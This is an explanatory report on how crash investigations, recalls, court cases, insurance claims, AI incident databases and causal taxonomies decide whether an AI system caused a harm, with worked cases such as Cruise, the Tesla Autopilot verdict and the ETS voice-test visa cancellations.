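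Whether the robotaxi caused that impact depends on what its driving is compared with. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, so replacing the software with a person might not have prevented the collision. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in its lane. It started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent added that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, because the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

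Different errors led to the dragging. After an impact, the software used the tracked position of the struck object to determine which side of the car had been hit. The car's laser scanners had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, so the tracked position was wrong and the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but because the software registered a side impact, the car tried to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its digital map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the car drove on.

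Correcting either the tracked position or the map would probably have prevented the dragging, so both errors pass the but-for test. A learned component may have produced the wrong position, but the public version doesn't show whether it did. Exponent ruled out another plausible cause, the system's failure to keep consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian. That error made no difference to the dragging because, after an impact, the system treated every object that was not a large vehicle as if it were a person.

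Exponent found no software faults, by which it apparently meant that nothing had malfunctioned. Koopman says this shows the need to look for "functional insufficiencies", where a system runs as built but cannot handle the situation. Exponent also relied on Cruise's data, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors.

Even so, the analysis contains far more than the crash reports. According to Koopman, Cruise left the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA and mentioned it only in the third, a month after the crash. Anyone relying on the first two reports would not have known about the second movement.

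### What recall filings name

When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with NHTSA, even if it can fix the defect with a wireless update. The form has separate fields for the defect, its cause, the component and the remedy.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) covers the software involved in the dragging, which was running on 950 vehicles. Cruise named the component as the "Collision Detection Subsystem" and wrote that the system had wrongly classified the impact as a side impact. It entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause, and its description of the defect doesn't mention the map. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall categorizes the component only as self-driving "software".

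An earlier Cruise recall comes closer to identifying a learned component. *Ads software error may cause crash*, a third-party copy of NHTSA's data from April 2023, covers 300 vehicles that might wrongly predict the movement of buses and tractor-trailers. A learned component was probably involved, because Exponent described Cruise's prediction system later that year as deep learning. The recall entry alone doesn't show this, since it lists the component only as "Electrical System". The model could also have predicted wrongly because it received bad tracking data.

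A third recall, in August 2024, concerned unexpected hard braking. NHTSA had good evidence about how Cruise's cars behaved. It had collected data on 7,632 hard-braking events and determined that the cars contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* lists several possible reasons for the braking, including a wrong prediction of a following vehicle's path and less precise sensing at close range, but it doesn't identify a cause or the component responsible.

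Waymo's and Tesla's recalls are similarly limited as evidence of whether a machine learning component caused a crash. In 2024 Waymo recalled 672 robotaxis after one hit a telephone pole in Phoenix. In its filing, Waymo explained that the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score" and that the map lacked a hard road edge there, but it didn't say whether a trained model had produced the score. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla added alerts and other controls to keep drivers attentive, not to improve the software's ability to drive.

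NHTSA usually bases a new investigation on what the cars did, before anyone knows which part caused it. In October 2025 it opened one into Teslas that had reportedly run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road, and another into Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses. In January 2026 it began investigating whether a Waymo robotaxi that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica had driven cautiously enough.

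A successful software update doesn't show which part was faulty either. Cruise told NHTSA that with its update, the robotaxi would have stayed where it was on 2 October. If the update kept the car still after any impact with a person, it would have prevented the dragging whether the original error was in the tracking, the rule for choosing a response or the map. A company can also compensate for a weak learned component by adding a hand-written rule instead of retraining it.

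### How a jury divided the fault

Federal law doesn't allow the NTSB's report on an accident as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so a court may have to establish the cause from other material. The court also has to decide who pays, which accident investigators don't do.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

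In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features whose absence the plaintiffs called a defect:

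- a geographical limit that would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

None of these requires proof that a trained model gave a wrong output. The third comes closest, because the function would have required the car to detect the parked SUV, but the alleged defect was that Tesla had not provided that function. The jury could therefore hold Tesla partly responsible without deciding how well any learned component had worked.

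The 33% is Tesla's share of responsibility for the crash, not a measure of how much of the crash Tesla caused. If the jury was right about the missing features, McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were both but-for causes of the whole crash, meaning it would not have happened if either had been absent.

The Chamber disputes that the features would have helped, arguing that McGee was overriding the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator and that no car available in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The geographical limit would have worked only by changing McGee's behaviour. Investigators cannot tell from the car's recordings whether he would have kept his eyes on the road with Autopilot unavailable or reached for the phone anyway.

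Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

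### Insurance claims as evidence of fault

Few crashes get a federal investigation or a jury trial, but many lead to insurance claims. In a *liability claim*, someone who was harmed seeks payment from the insurer of the person or company they hold responsible. Counting only these claims leaves out many crashes that the automated car did not cause.

A team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used this method in a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's robotaxis. They compared Waymo's claims with a benchmark for human drivers, based on Swiss Re's data from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to generate 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims. Waymo had nine and two, which is 88% and 92% fewer. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large, though two injury claims are too few to give a precise rate.

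This approach has a denominator, which the federal crash reports lack, and its measure of fault applies to both people and robotaxis. But a claim is not a finding of cause. An insurer may settle a doubtful claim because fighting it would cost more, and people may be quicker to claim against a large company than against another driver. A claim against Waymo also covers the whole service, so a misclassified pedestrian, a worn brake and a remote worker's mistake would all count the same.

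The method works less well for Level 2 cars, where a person is legally the driver. After a crash like the one in Key Largo, the injured people would normally claim against the driver's insurance. Counting those claims would attribute all of the responsibility to McGee, although the jury assigned a third of it to Tesla.

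## When does a general AI incident database count an event as caused by AI?

General AI incident databases cover all kinds of AI products, from robotaxis to chatbots, while device reports and crash reports each cover one kind of product. Companies have no duty to report to these databases. Researchers often use three of them: the AI Incident Database (AIID), a monitor run by the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), and a repository run by AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote its own definition of AI harm and applied it to incidents already in the AIID.

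### Four definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that an implicated system must have played an important part in the chain of events but need not be the main cause. They recommend a version of the but-for test, in which editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority.

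CSET requires the harm, or potential harm, to be "directly linked to the behavior of an AI system". The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* lists four elements that must all be present: an entity, a harm event or issue the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour.

The OECD's definition requires a looser causal link. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. An event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not is a "hazard".

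The front page of the AIAAIC repository describes its contents as incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation". But AIAAIC's submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, uses the wording "driven by or relating to", so an event can qualify by relating to the technology without being caused by it.

| | What must have happened | Link to the technology | Which technology |
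|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Alleged harm or near harm | The system is "implicated" | A technical or human-and-technical arrangement in which AI plays a meaningful role |
| CSET | Harm or potential harm to an entity | Direct, through the system's behaviour | AI, as each user of the framework defines it |
| OECD | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | Direct or indirect | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs |
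| AIAAIC | An incident or a controversy | "Driven by" or "relating to" | AI, algorithms and automation |

The OECD's definition also differs from the AIID's by including the "development" of AI systems. If a company copied books without permission to train a model, the OECD's definition could cover the violation of the writers' rights even if nobody had used the model yet. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors not to record an event merely because somebody collected data for AI training.

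### Who decides, and on what evidence

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, even if they are unsure whether the event qualifies. Editors then check for a specific event, an identifiable AI system with a causal role, a harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence. One source can be enough if it supports the essential facts. Editors prefer public documents such as court filings and regulators' notices, followed by independent journalism. They can use a social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it.

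These checks do exclude some events. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employees' data because of ordinary access controls. No AI component caused the exposure, so the event doesn't belong in the AIID.

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor retrieves events tagged with AI-related concepts. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI language model, filters out those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each event's articles, and the most common classification among them becomes the event's label.

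The OECD does not independently verify the articles. Its methodology page gives the monitor's output as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to treat later ones as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for studying causes, which often come to light much later. Cruise's outside investigators, for example, published their findings almost four months after the San Francisco collision. AIID editors, by contrast, attach later reports to the original incident, and can reclassify or remove it if the evidence no longer shows that AI was involved.

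AIAAIC accepts submissions from the public and reviews them against its own criteria. It is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system seems to have contributed to a controversy or backlash. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the repository began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. This may explain why a controversy is enough for inclusion, since a company's reputation can suffer even if its algorithm did no harm.

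### Why an allegation is enough

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) chose to record allegations. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) wrote that the decision to include an event usually depends on whether someone alleges that it meets the criteria. They wanted to provide a forum for working out what an AI incident is, and a strict standard of proof would have required them to define one first. The editors also made the criteria open to change because, according to the database, there are no clear lines between algorithms, intelligence and the harms they cause.

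Database editors work mostly from news stories, lawsuits and company statements, so they rarely see the model or its logs. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out that even the developer may lack the necessary information, because a customer has altered the system or somebody has destroyed the logs. They add that it can be impossible to know whether a harm would have happened without the AI, but argue that this should not stop people from recording incidents, just as similar uncertainty has not stopped people in aviation or cybersecurity from recording them.

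This seems to conflict with the but-for test in the 2026 guide, even though Atherton and McGregor also co-wrote the 2024 paper. But the guide requires only a judgement about what would "probably" have happened, and editors can often make it by assuming that the source is right. If TruDi did mislead a surgeon, as one of the patients alleges, then it was probably a but-for cause of her stroke. An editor can accept that without knowing whether TruDi misled anyone.

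An AIID entry is therefore usually an allegation that the system caused the event. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident's title is not a finding of technical causation, and tell editors to use words like "reportedly" where the facts are disputed. The low standard of proof is useful for finding cases to investigate, because it leaves fewer real cases unrecorded and investigators can discard false allegations later. It is less suited to counting how often AI causes harm.

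### Cases that are hard to count

Paeth and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and described the ones editors found most difficult. One was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the problematic parts of the algorithm. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many children went into foster care. Editors could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family's experience as a separate one.

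Repeated failures are also hard to classify. Several crashes may involve the same model of car and the same driving software, but the reports often contain no technical details that distinguish them, and some investigations group crashes together. The AI Incident Database has a "variant" category for a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors need to know the causes to use this category properly, but for many crashes nobody outside the company knows them.

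Some alleged harms fall on society as a whole. One AIID entry concerns YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which reportedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Paeth and colleagues think it is unclear whether any individual viewer was directly harmed, but the AIID includes such cases because of the danger to public debate. The but-for test is particularly difficult to apply to them, because someone must guess what political debate would have been like without the recommendations.

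### Was there an AI system at all?

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* lists the fields that CSET's researchers filled in when coding incidents, including "Does the incident involve an AI system?" Annotators choose "maybe" when they cannot easily tell AI from ordinary automation or from an *expert rules system*, in which people write the rules by hand.

Another field records the system's methods, such as neural networks, decision trees or rules. CSET expected that annotators would probably lack the information to fill it in, and told them to enter "unclear" if so. For many incidents, then, a careful reader of the public reports cannot tell whether the system had a learned component, let alone whether that component was at fault.

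CSET separately assesses whether the technology can be "directly and clearly linked" to the outcome. A "yes" means that the technology's behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and that the harm *may* not have occurred if the technology had acted differently. The second condition is easier to meet than the AIID's, under which the harm *probably* would not have occurred in the same way.

CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. A substantial share of the incidents did not meet CSET's definition of AI harm. In the AI Incident Database's charts, 21 of 28 transport incidents met the definition, compared with 7 of 15 in health and social work. These numbers are small, and the charts don't show which of the definition's four elements the other incidents lacked.

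### One late appointment, four tests

Suppose a hospital uses software to schedule follow-up appointments. A model trained on past patient records estimates each patient's risk of complications. A rule written by a programmer then gives patients above a cut-off an appointment within a week, and everyone else one in three months. The programmer meant to set the cut-off at 2% but typed 20%. A patient with a sound risk estimate of 8% therefore gets the later appointment, and falls seriously ill in the second month. A newspaper reports that the hospital's AI delayed the patient's care.

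The AIID would probably accept this case. Atherton and McGregor count rules and workflows as possible parts of an AI system, so an editor can treat the whole scheduler as the system, and the patient would probably have been seen sooner without its output. They also write that the "AI component" must be causally implicated, which sounds narrower. Whether the risk model meets that condition depends on whether we imagine removing its estimate or correcting it. Removing the estimate might have changed the appointment, because the rule would have had nothing to act on, but correcting it would have made no difference because it was already correct. The guide's but-for question is about what would have happened without the output, which supports including the case.

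It also meets the OECD's definition, because the use of the model led indirectly to an injury. But the monitor might miss it if the newspaper wrote "scheduling software" and the article had no AI-related tag. AIAAIC could include the case without anyone knowing that the software contained a learned model, because the rule is itself an algorithm.

CSET's test is the hardest to apply. If the whole scheduler counts as the AI system, its behaviour led directly to the delay. If only the risk model counts as AI, the mistyped rule comes between the model and the harm, and an annotator could reasonably choose "maybe". Users of CSET's framework have to choose their own definition of AI, so two users could disagree about this patient without either making a mistake. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some may want to track harm from algorithms in general and others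 only from machine learning.

Small changes to the case separate the tests further:

| | AIID | CSET | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned estimate, mistyped rule, patient falls ill | Probably included | Depends on the definition of AI | Included | Included |
| The same, but the estimate comes from a hand-written checklist | Possibly included, as a prediction | "Maybe" an AI system | Doubtful | Included |
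| Learned estimate, nobody falls ill, but patients protest about secret scoring | Probably not an incident | Possibly a potential harm | A hazard at most, unless it violated their rights | Included |

None of the tests requires finding out whether the learned component was at fault. In the original case, at least three of the four could count the patient's illness as an AI incident, although the mistake was a typing error in hand-written code.

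### How many incidents, and whose?

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections as they stood in early September 2026. Screening the OECD's entries and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor. The AIID contained more than 1,200 incidents in 2025, according to CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*. Its entry on Donna Fernihough's operation with TruDi is number 1528, so the database now probably has over 1,500.

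About two-thirds of the combined incidents therefore come from the collection with no human editors. Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to screen them again, keeping an event only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed to it. They also used language models to sort the incidents by type of risk. They compared the labels on 100 incidents with a human's and found very good agreement.

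Deliberate misuse, such as deepfake scams, accounted for 43% of the 9,001 incidents. Only 13% fell into the category for AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, although some failures, such as false answers from chatbots, belong in other categories. In misuse cases, the learned component may have done what its user wanted, so the total is a poor measure of the number of AI malfunctions.

Allmendinger and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes, so they compared the incidents with 18,229 filings that 328 companies made to the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filings from both before and after the event. In half of these, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk at either time. Companies had disclosed the risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation.

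The researchers counted a company as involved if it was the *provider*, which put the AI system on the market under its own name, or the *deployer*, which used it. They did not count the supplier of a component, such as the general-purpose model inside another company's chatbot. When they added these suppliers as a check, the sample grew by 53 incidents to 1,954, and two of the original incidents changed category. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk rose from 50.0% to 50.1%.

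Leaving out suppliers made almost no difference to the findings about disclosure, but this doesn't mean that suppliers' components are rarely involved in harm. The study covers only companies that file with the regulator, which excludes OpenAI, a company linked to more incidents than any in the study except Alphabet. The researchers also could not test another 23 links to suppliers because the relevant filings were missing from their data. And they could identify a supplier only if the incident record or a linked article named it. AIID editors are not allowed to guess which company built a model, so if a hospital doesn't disclose whose risk model it uses, the supplier will not appear in the record.

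To find suppliers, the researchers instructed the language model to identify the "implicated component" of each system. This comes unusually close to asking which component caused the harm, but the instructions define the implicated component as the part that failed *or* the part that the harm acted through. In the scheduling case, the rule failed, while the harm arguably acted through the patient's accurate risk estimate, so either could be the implicated component.

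## Why do taxonomies assign different causes to the same incident?

Researchers can label the incidents in a database using a *taxonomy*, a set of categories with rules for applying them. Some taxonomies classify the harm. CSET's harm framework separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. The MIT AI Risk Repository's domain taxonomy has seven broad areas, such as discrimination and malicious use, and 24 narrower ones. Other taxonomies classify why the harm happened, and they can assign different causes to the same incident.

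*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that having different taxonomies may be useful. Each can be used to answer a different question about the same event. Conflicting definitions of "incident" do cause problems, because they determine who must report what. Having several taxonomies becomes a problem when a reader treats the answer from one of them as the cause of the event.

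### A voice test and thousands of cancelled visas

CSET describes a case in which the answers differ. Immigrants to the United Kingdom had to show that they could speak English, and many took a test run by ETS, an international testing organisation. To catch people who sat the test for others, ETS used voice recognition software to check whether the same voice appeared on several recordings. If the software flagged a recording, two staff members had to agree before ETS declared the result invalid.

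Over three years, the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Staff declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid and the rest questionable. ETS gave the list of invalid results to the UK government, which cancelled thousands of visas and began deportations.

Some of the test-takers accused of cheating may have done so. But if an honest test-taker lost a visa, there were probably at least three but-for causes: the software's flag, the reviewers' agreement and the government's decision to rely on the result. A harm taxonomy can record the lost visa without its causes, but a causal taxonomy has to account for them.

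### Goals, methods and failures

*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for the AI Incident Database. A coder first records what the system was for, which news reports nearly always make clear. The coder then infers how the system worked from expert knowledge and earlier incidents with the same goal. Finally, the coder infers what went wrong technically, such as biased data or concept drift.

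The coder marks each label as "known" if nearly certain, or "potential" if less sure, then links it to a passage in a report and explains the reasoning. Even a "known" label is only almost certainly relevant to the incident, and the harm might still have happened without the factor it names.

In the ETS case, voice recognition would be a "known" goal under GMF. The failure could be training data with too few non-native speakers, or a cut-off for a "match" that was too low. CSET's account doesn't include enough detail to tell which, so both would be "potential" failures. Biased training data would be a fault in the learned component, but a person may have set the cut-off by hand. GMF has no label for the reviewers who upheld the flags, because it covers only technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

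### Human, AI or other

The MIT causal taxonomy classifies an incident by the responsible entity (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intentional (intentional, unintentional or other) and when the problem arose (before deployment, after deployment or other). A coder needs little technical evidence but has to judge people's intentions. The only category for expressing doubt is "other", though MIT's incident pages also show the level of confidence in the classification.

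A coder could easily label the ETS case "unintentional" and "after deployment". The entity is harder to code, because the cause could be either the software that made the false match or the people who acted on it. Choosing "other" would avoid that decision but would not record that the software's error did harm only because people accepted it.

Still, a short list of answers is quick to apply to thousands of incidents, and the choice is often obvious. If a criminal clones someone's voice to commit fraud, the responsible entity is human. The taxonomy can therefore show whether deliberate harm is becoming more common. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Timeline*, the share of incidents attributed to humans and the share classed as intentional both rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

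The human share could have risen simply because reports of deepfakes grew faster than other reports, even if learned components failed as often as before. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of the reported incidents, up sharply since 2022. MIT also designed the taxonomy for risks, not for events that have already happened, and Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open question whether risk categories can be adapted to incidents.

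### Six mechanisms of harm

CSET's *mechanisms of harm* describe how an incident unfolded. Three are intentional:

- harm by design, where the developer built the system to do harm
- misuse, where a user does harm against the developer's intentions
- attacks on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures, including errors, malfunctions and biased output
- failures of human oversight
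- integration harm, where a working system does harm because of the setting it is used in

For example, Starbucks used a program to match staff shifts to expected customer numbers, which left workers with constantly changing hours. CSET counts this as integration harm.

CSET presents the ETS case as a failure of human oversight. The reviewers probably trusted the software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. CSET's scheme can therefore record the interaction between reviewers and software, which the MIT question leaves out. The scheme also allows several mechanisms per incident, so a coder could add "AI failure", since CSET calls the software flawed.

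To use these categories, a coder has to know what the developers and users intended. CSET assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, CSET could not tell harm by design from misuse in 48, because outsiders often don't know which model a system uses. Its chart shows these 48 separately.

CSET's older harm framework also has a few fields that bear on cause. One, described by the AI Incident Database, records how independently the system acted. ETS's software would get the lowest level of autonomy because it gave information to people who then decided. A reader who saw only this field might conclude that those people were firmly in control, although they rarely cleared anyone the software had flagged.

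| Scheme | Plausible answer for the ETS case |
|---|---|
| GMF | Potentially biased training data, or potentially a bad cut-off |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment |
| CSET's mechanisms | Failure of human oversight, possibly with an AI failure |
| CSET's autonomy field | The software only informed a human decision |

### One primary cause or several?

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigns only one primary failure to each of 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI plausibly harmed a child or created a credible risk of harm. Most of the incidents came from the OECD's monitor. If a report described several failures, the paper uses the one most directly implicated in the harm.

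| Type of primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational or deployment failure | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

When each incident gets only one code, the counts sum to the number of incidents, and coders have to choose one cause instead of listing everything that went wrong. Pittaras and McGregor's coders gave their first 41 incidents an average of 3.78 technical failure causes each. A list like that may not help much in deciding which problem to fix first.

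Assigning each incident a single code leaves its other necessary faults unrecorded. A learned component could have been a but-for cause in many of the 1,135 incidents outside the technical category, so 15% is not the share of incidents to which a model's error contributed. Jiao and colleagues say that their counts do not cover every failure in the chain, and they describe the links they found between harms and failures as associations, not causes.

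CSET linked 89 of its 200 incidents (45%) to AI failures, three times the share in the child study. Part of the gap is probably because CSET allowed several mechanisms per incident. But CSET also defined AI failure broadly and didn't limit its sample to children, so comparing the two figures doesn't reveal how much of the gap comes from allowing several mechanisms.

Coders could record every cause that the evidence supports and mark one as primary. The OECD's proposed reporting form partly does this. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it records whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and has categories for overreliance, misuse and human error. Designing categories that don't overlap is harder. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether such categories can cover all incidents without being too coarse to be informative.

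### Nearest cause or root cause?

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school in the Baltimore area mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun. Armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the detector's unreliability as the primary failure and the lack of human confirmation before an armed response as a contributing one.

This result is odd for a rule that favours the nearest cause, because the decision to send armed police came after the detector's mistake and was closer to the handcuffing. Jiao and colleagues even describe the model's error as ordinary and attribute the incident's severity to how the alarm was escalated. Their choice is defensible, since the detector's error started the episode, but it shows that coders can disagree about which cause is nearest. A coder who followed this example would probably call the ETS case a technical failure, whereas CSET calls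 it a failure of human oversight.

Coders still have good reasons to record the nearest cause. News reports usually describe the last steps before a harm in the most detail, and a search for deeper causes has no obvious end. Poor training may have caused the ETS reviewers' mistakes, a tight budget may have caused the poor training, and so on.

Fixing the nearest cause may not prevent the next harm. New reviewers at ETS would have worked with the same software, which flagged almost everyone. The aviation industry records both near and deep causes using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes. The system classifies causes at four levels, including unsafe supervision and the influence of the organisation. This works in aviation because investigators can question the people involved and examine company records. Someone classifying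 an AI incident from three newspaper articles usually can't fill in the upper levels.

### Can a coder infer a technical cause from the news?

Across Pittaras and McGregor's 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". That figure includes the labels for goals, which are the easiest to establish. The average incident had 7.41 labels (1.20 for goals, 2.43 for methods and 3.78 for failures), of which about 3.6 were "known". If all the goal labels were known, about 61% of the labels for methods and failures were only potential.

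Pittaras and McGregor have a reasonable case for these inferences. Companies seldom explain why their systems failed, but systems built for the same purpose often use similar methods and share weaknesses. An expert who knows how voice recognition usually fails can make a better guess about the ETS software than a journalist. Engineers can use a label marked as potential to decide what to test, and others can correct it when better evidence appears.

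Guesses can spread because coders consult earlier labels. Suppose a coder gives one voice recognition incident the potential label "biased data", and later coders look it up and give nine similar incidents the same label. The database now seems to contain ten cases of biased data, although nobody has examined any of the systems. Counting only "known" labels would reduce this problem but also discard many of the labels that make the taxonomy useful.

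GMF is also hard to apply to incidents in which nothing failed technically, such as a deepfake that looks exactly as its maker wanted. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying GMF to these incidents. That is sensible, but percentages calculated from GMF labels then describe only incidents in which a coder already suspected a technical failure.

### How often do coders agree?

If two people read the same reports and choose different causes, at least one of the labels is unreliable. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

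κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters for questions like MIT's about timing, where nearly every incident gets the same answer. If two coders each chose "after deployment" for a random 97% of incidents, they would agree on about 94% without reading any of them, but their kappa would be zero.

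Jiao and colleagues measured agreement with a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Two coders independently labelled the same 150 incidents, and alpha was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure. By convention, firm conclusions need an alpha above 0.80, and tentative ones need at least 0.67. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat their findings about failures as provisional. News stories may describe harms better than they explain them, which would lower agreement on causes, but a gap of 0.06 in one study is weak evidence of this.

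The coders had the most trouble telling a breach of social expectations from a breach of rules, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within a single row of the table above, so the totals for the four broad types may be more reliable than the counts for narrower categories. However, Jiao and colleagues did not report agreement on the broad types separately.

The AI Incident Database publishes each annotator's classifications under CSET's harm framework on a separate page, such as *CSETv1 Annotator 3*, so readers can see disagreements that a single agreed label would hide. Paeth and colleagues report, without giving a kappa, that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but did not eliminate them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experiences.

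Coders can agree closely on causes under better conditions. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers tested and refined their rules on a pilot sample, then sorted 156 incidents at services that run AI models into four root causes, including infrastructure failures and model configuration failures. When they relabelled 31 of the incidents, kappa was 0.89. Four well-defined categories are easier to apply than dozens of vague ones, and engineers studying a production service presumably have better evidence than newspaper readers.

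Agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, though. Two coders who rely on the same mistaken article can agree perfectly.

### Language models as coders

MIT uses a language model to classify incidents from the AI Incident Database. For the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), human reviewers classified incidents independently and then agreed on a final label for each. MIT used these labels to compare seven models with its existing one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident View* says that its classifier agrees with the expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, which is not a demanding standard if experts often disagree about causes.

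Some other results show higher agreement, but on easier questions. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.76 between two people labelling how organisations responded to incidents, and 0.84 and 0.88 between a language model and each person. A news report may state that a company withdrew a product but not why the product failed.

Models can also classify the same incident differently. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), two models received the same instructions and the same records of 252 incidents involving AI agents. Their classifications differed in some way for 134 incidents (53%), though not always on the cause. A third model's vote settled most of the differences. If two causes fitted an incident, the instructions were to choose the one closest to the agent's decision, so this tie-breaking rule partly determined which causes appeared in the results.

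*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three models to sort 6,639 incidents and treated unanimous answers as more trustworthy. It reports less confidence in the results for 342 incidents from AIAAIC, whose entries read like news summaries. Unanimity is useful evidence, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### Choosing the question before the label

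*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a precise question instead of a universal list of causes. Its SORT framework builds each question from a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe: "Among [subjects] that [have this opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?"

The same harm can lead to several valid questions. For the ETS case, an analyst could ask either of these:

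- Among honest test-takers whose recordings the software checked, how many lost their visas each year?
- Among honest test-takers whose recordings the software checked, how many did it wrongly flag each year?

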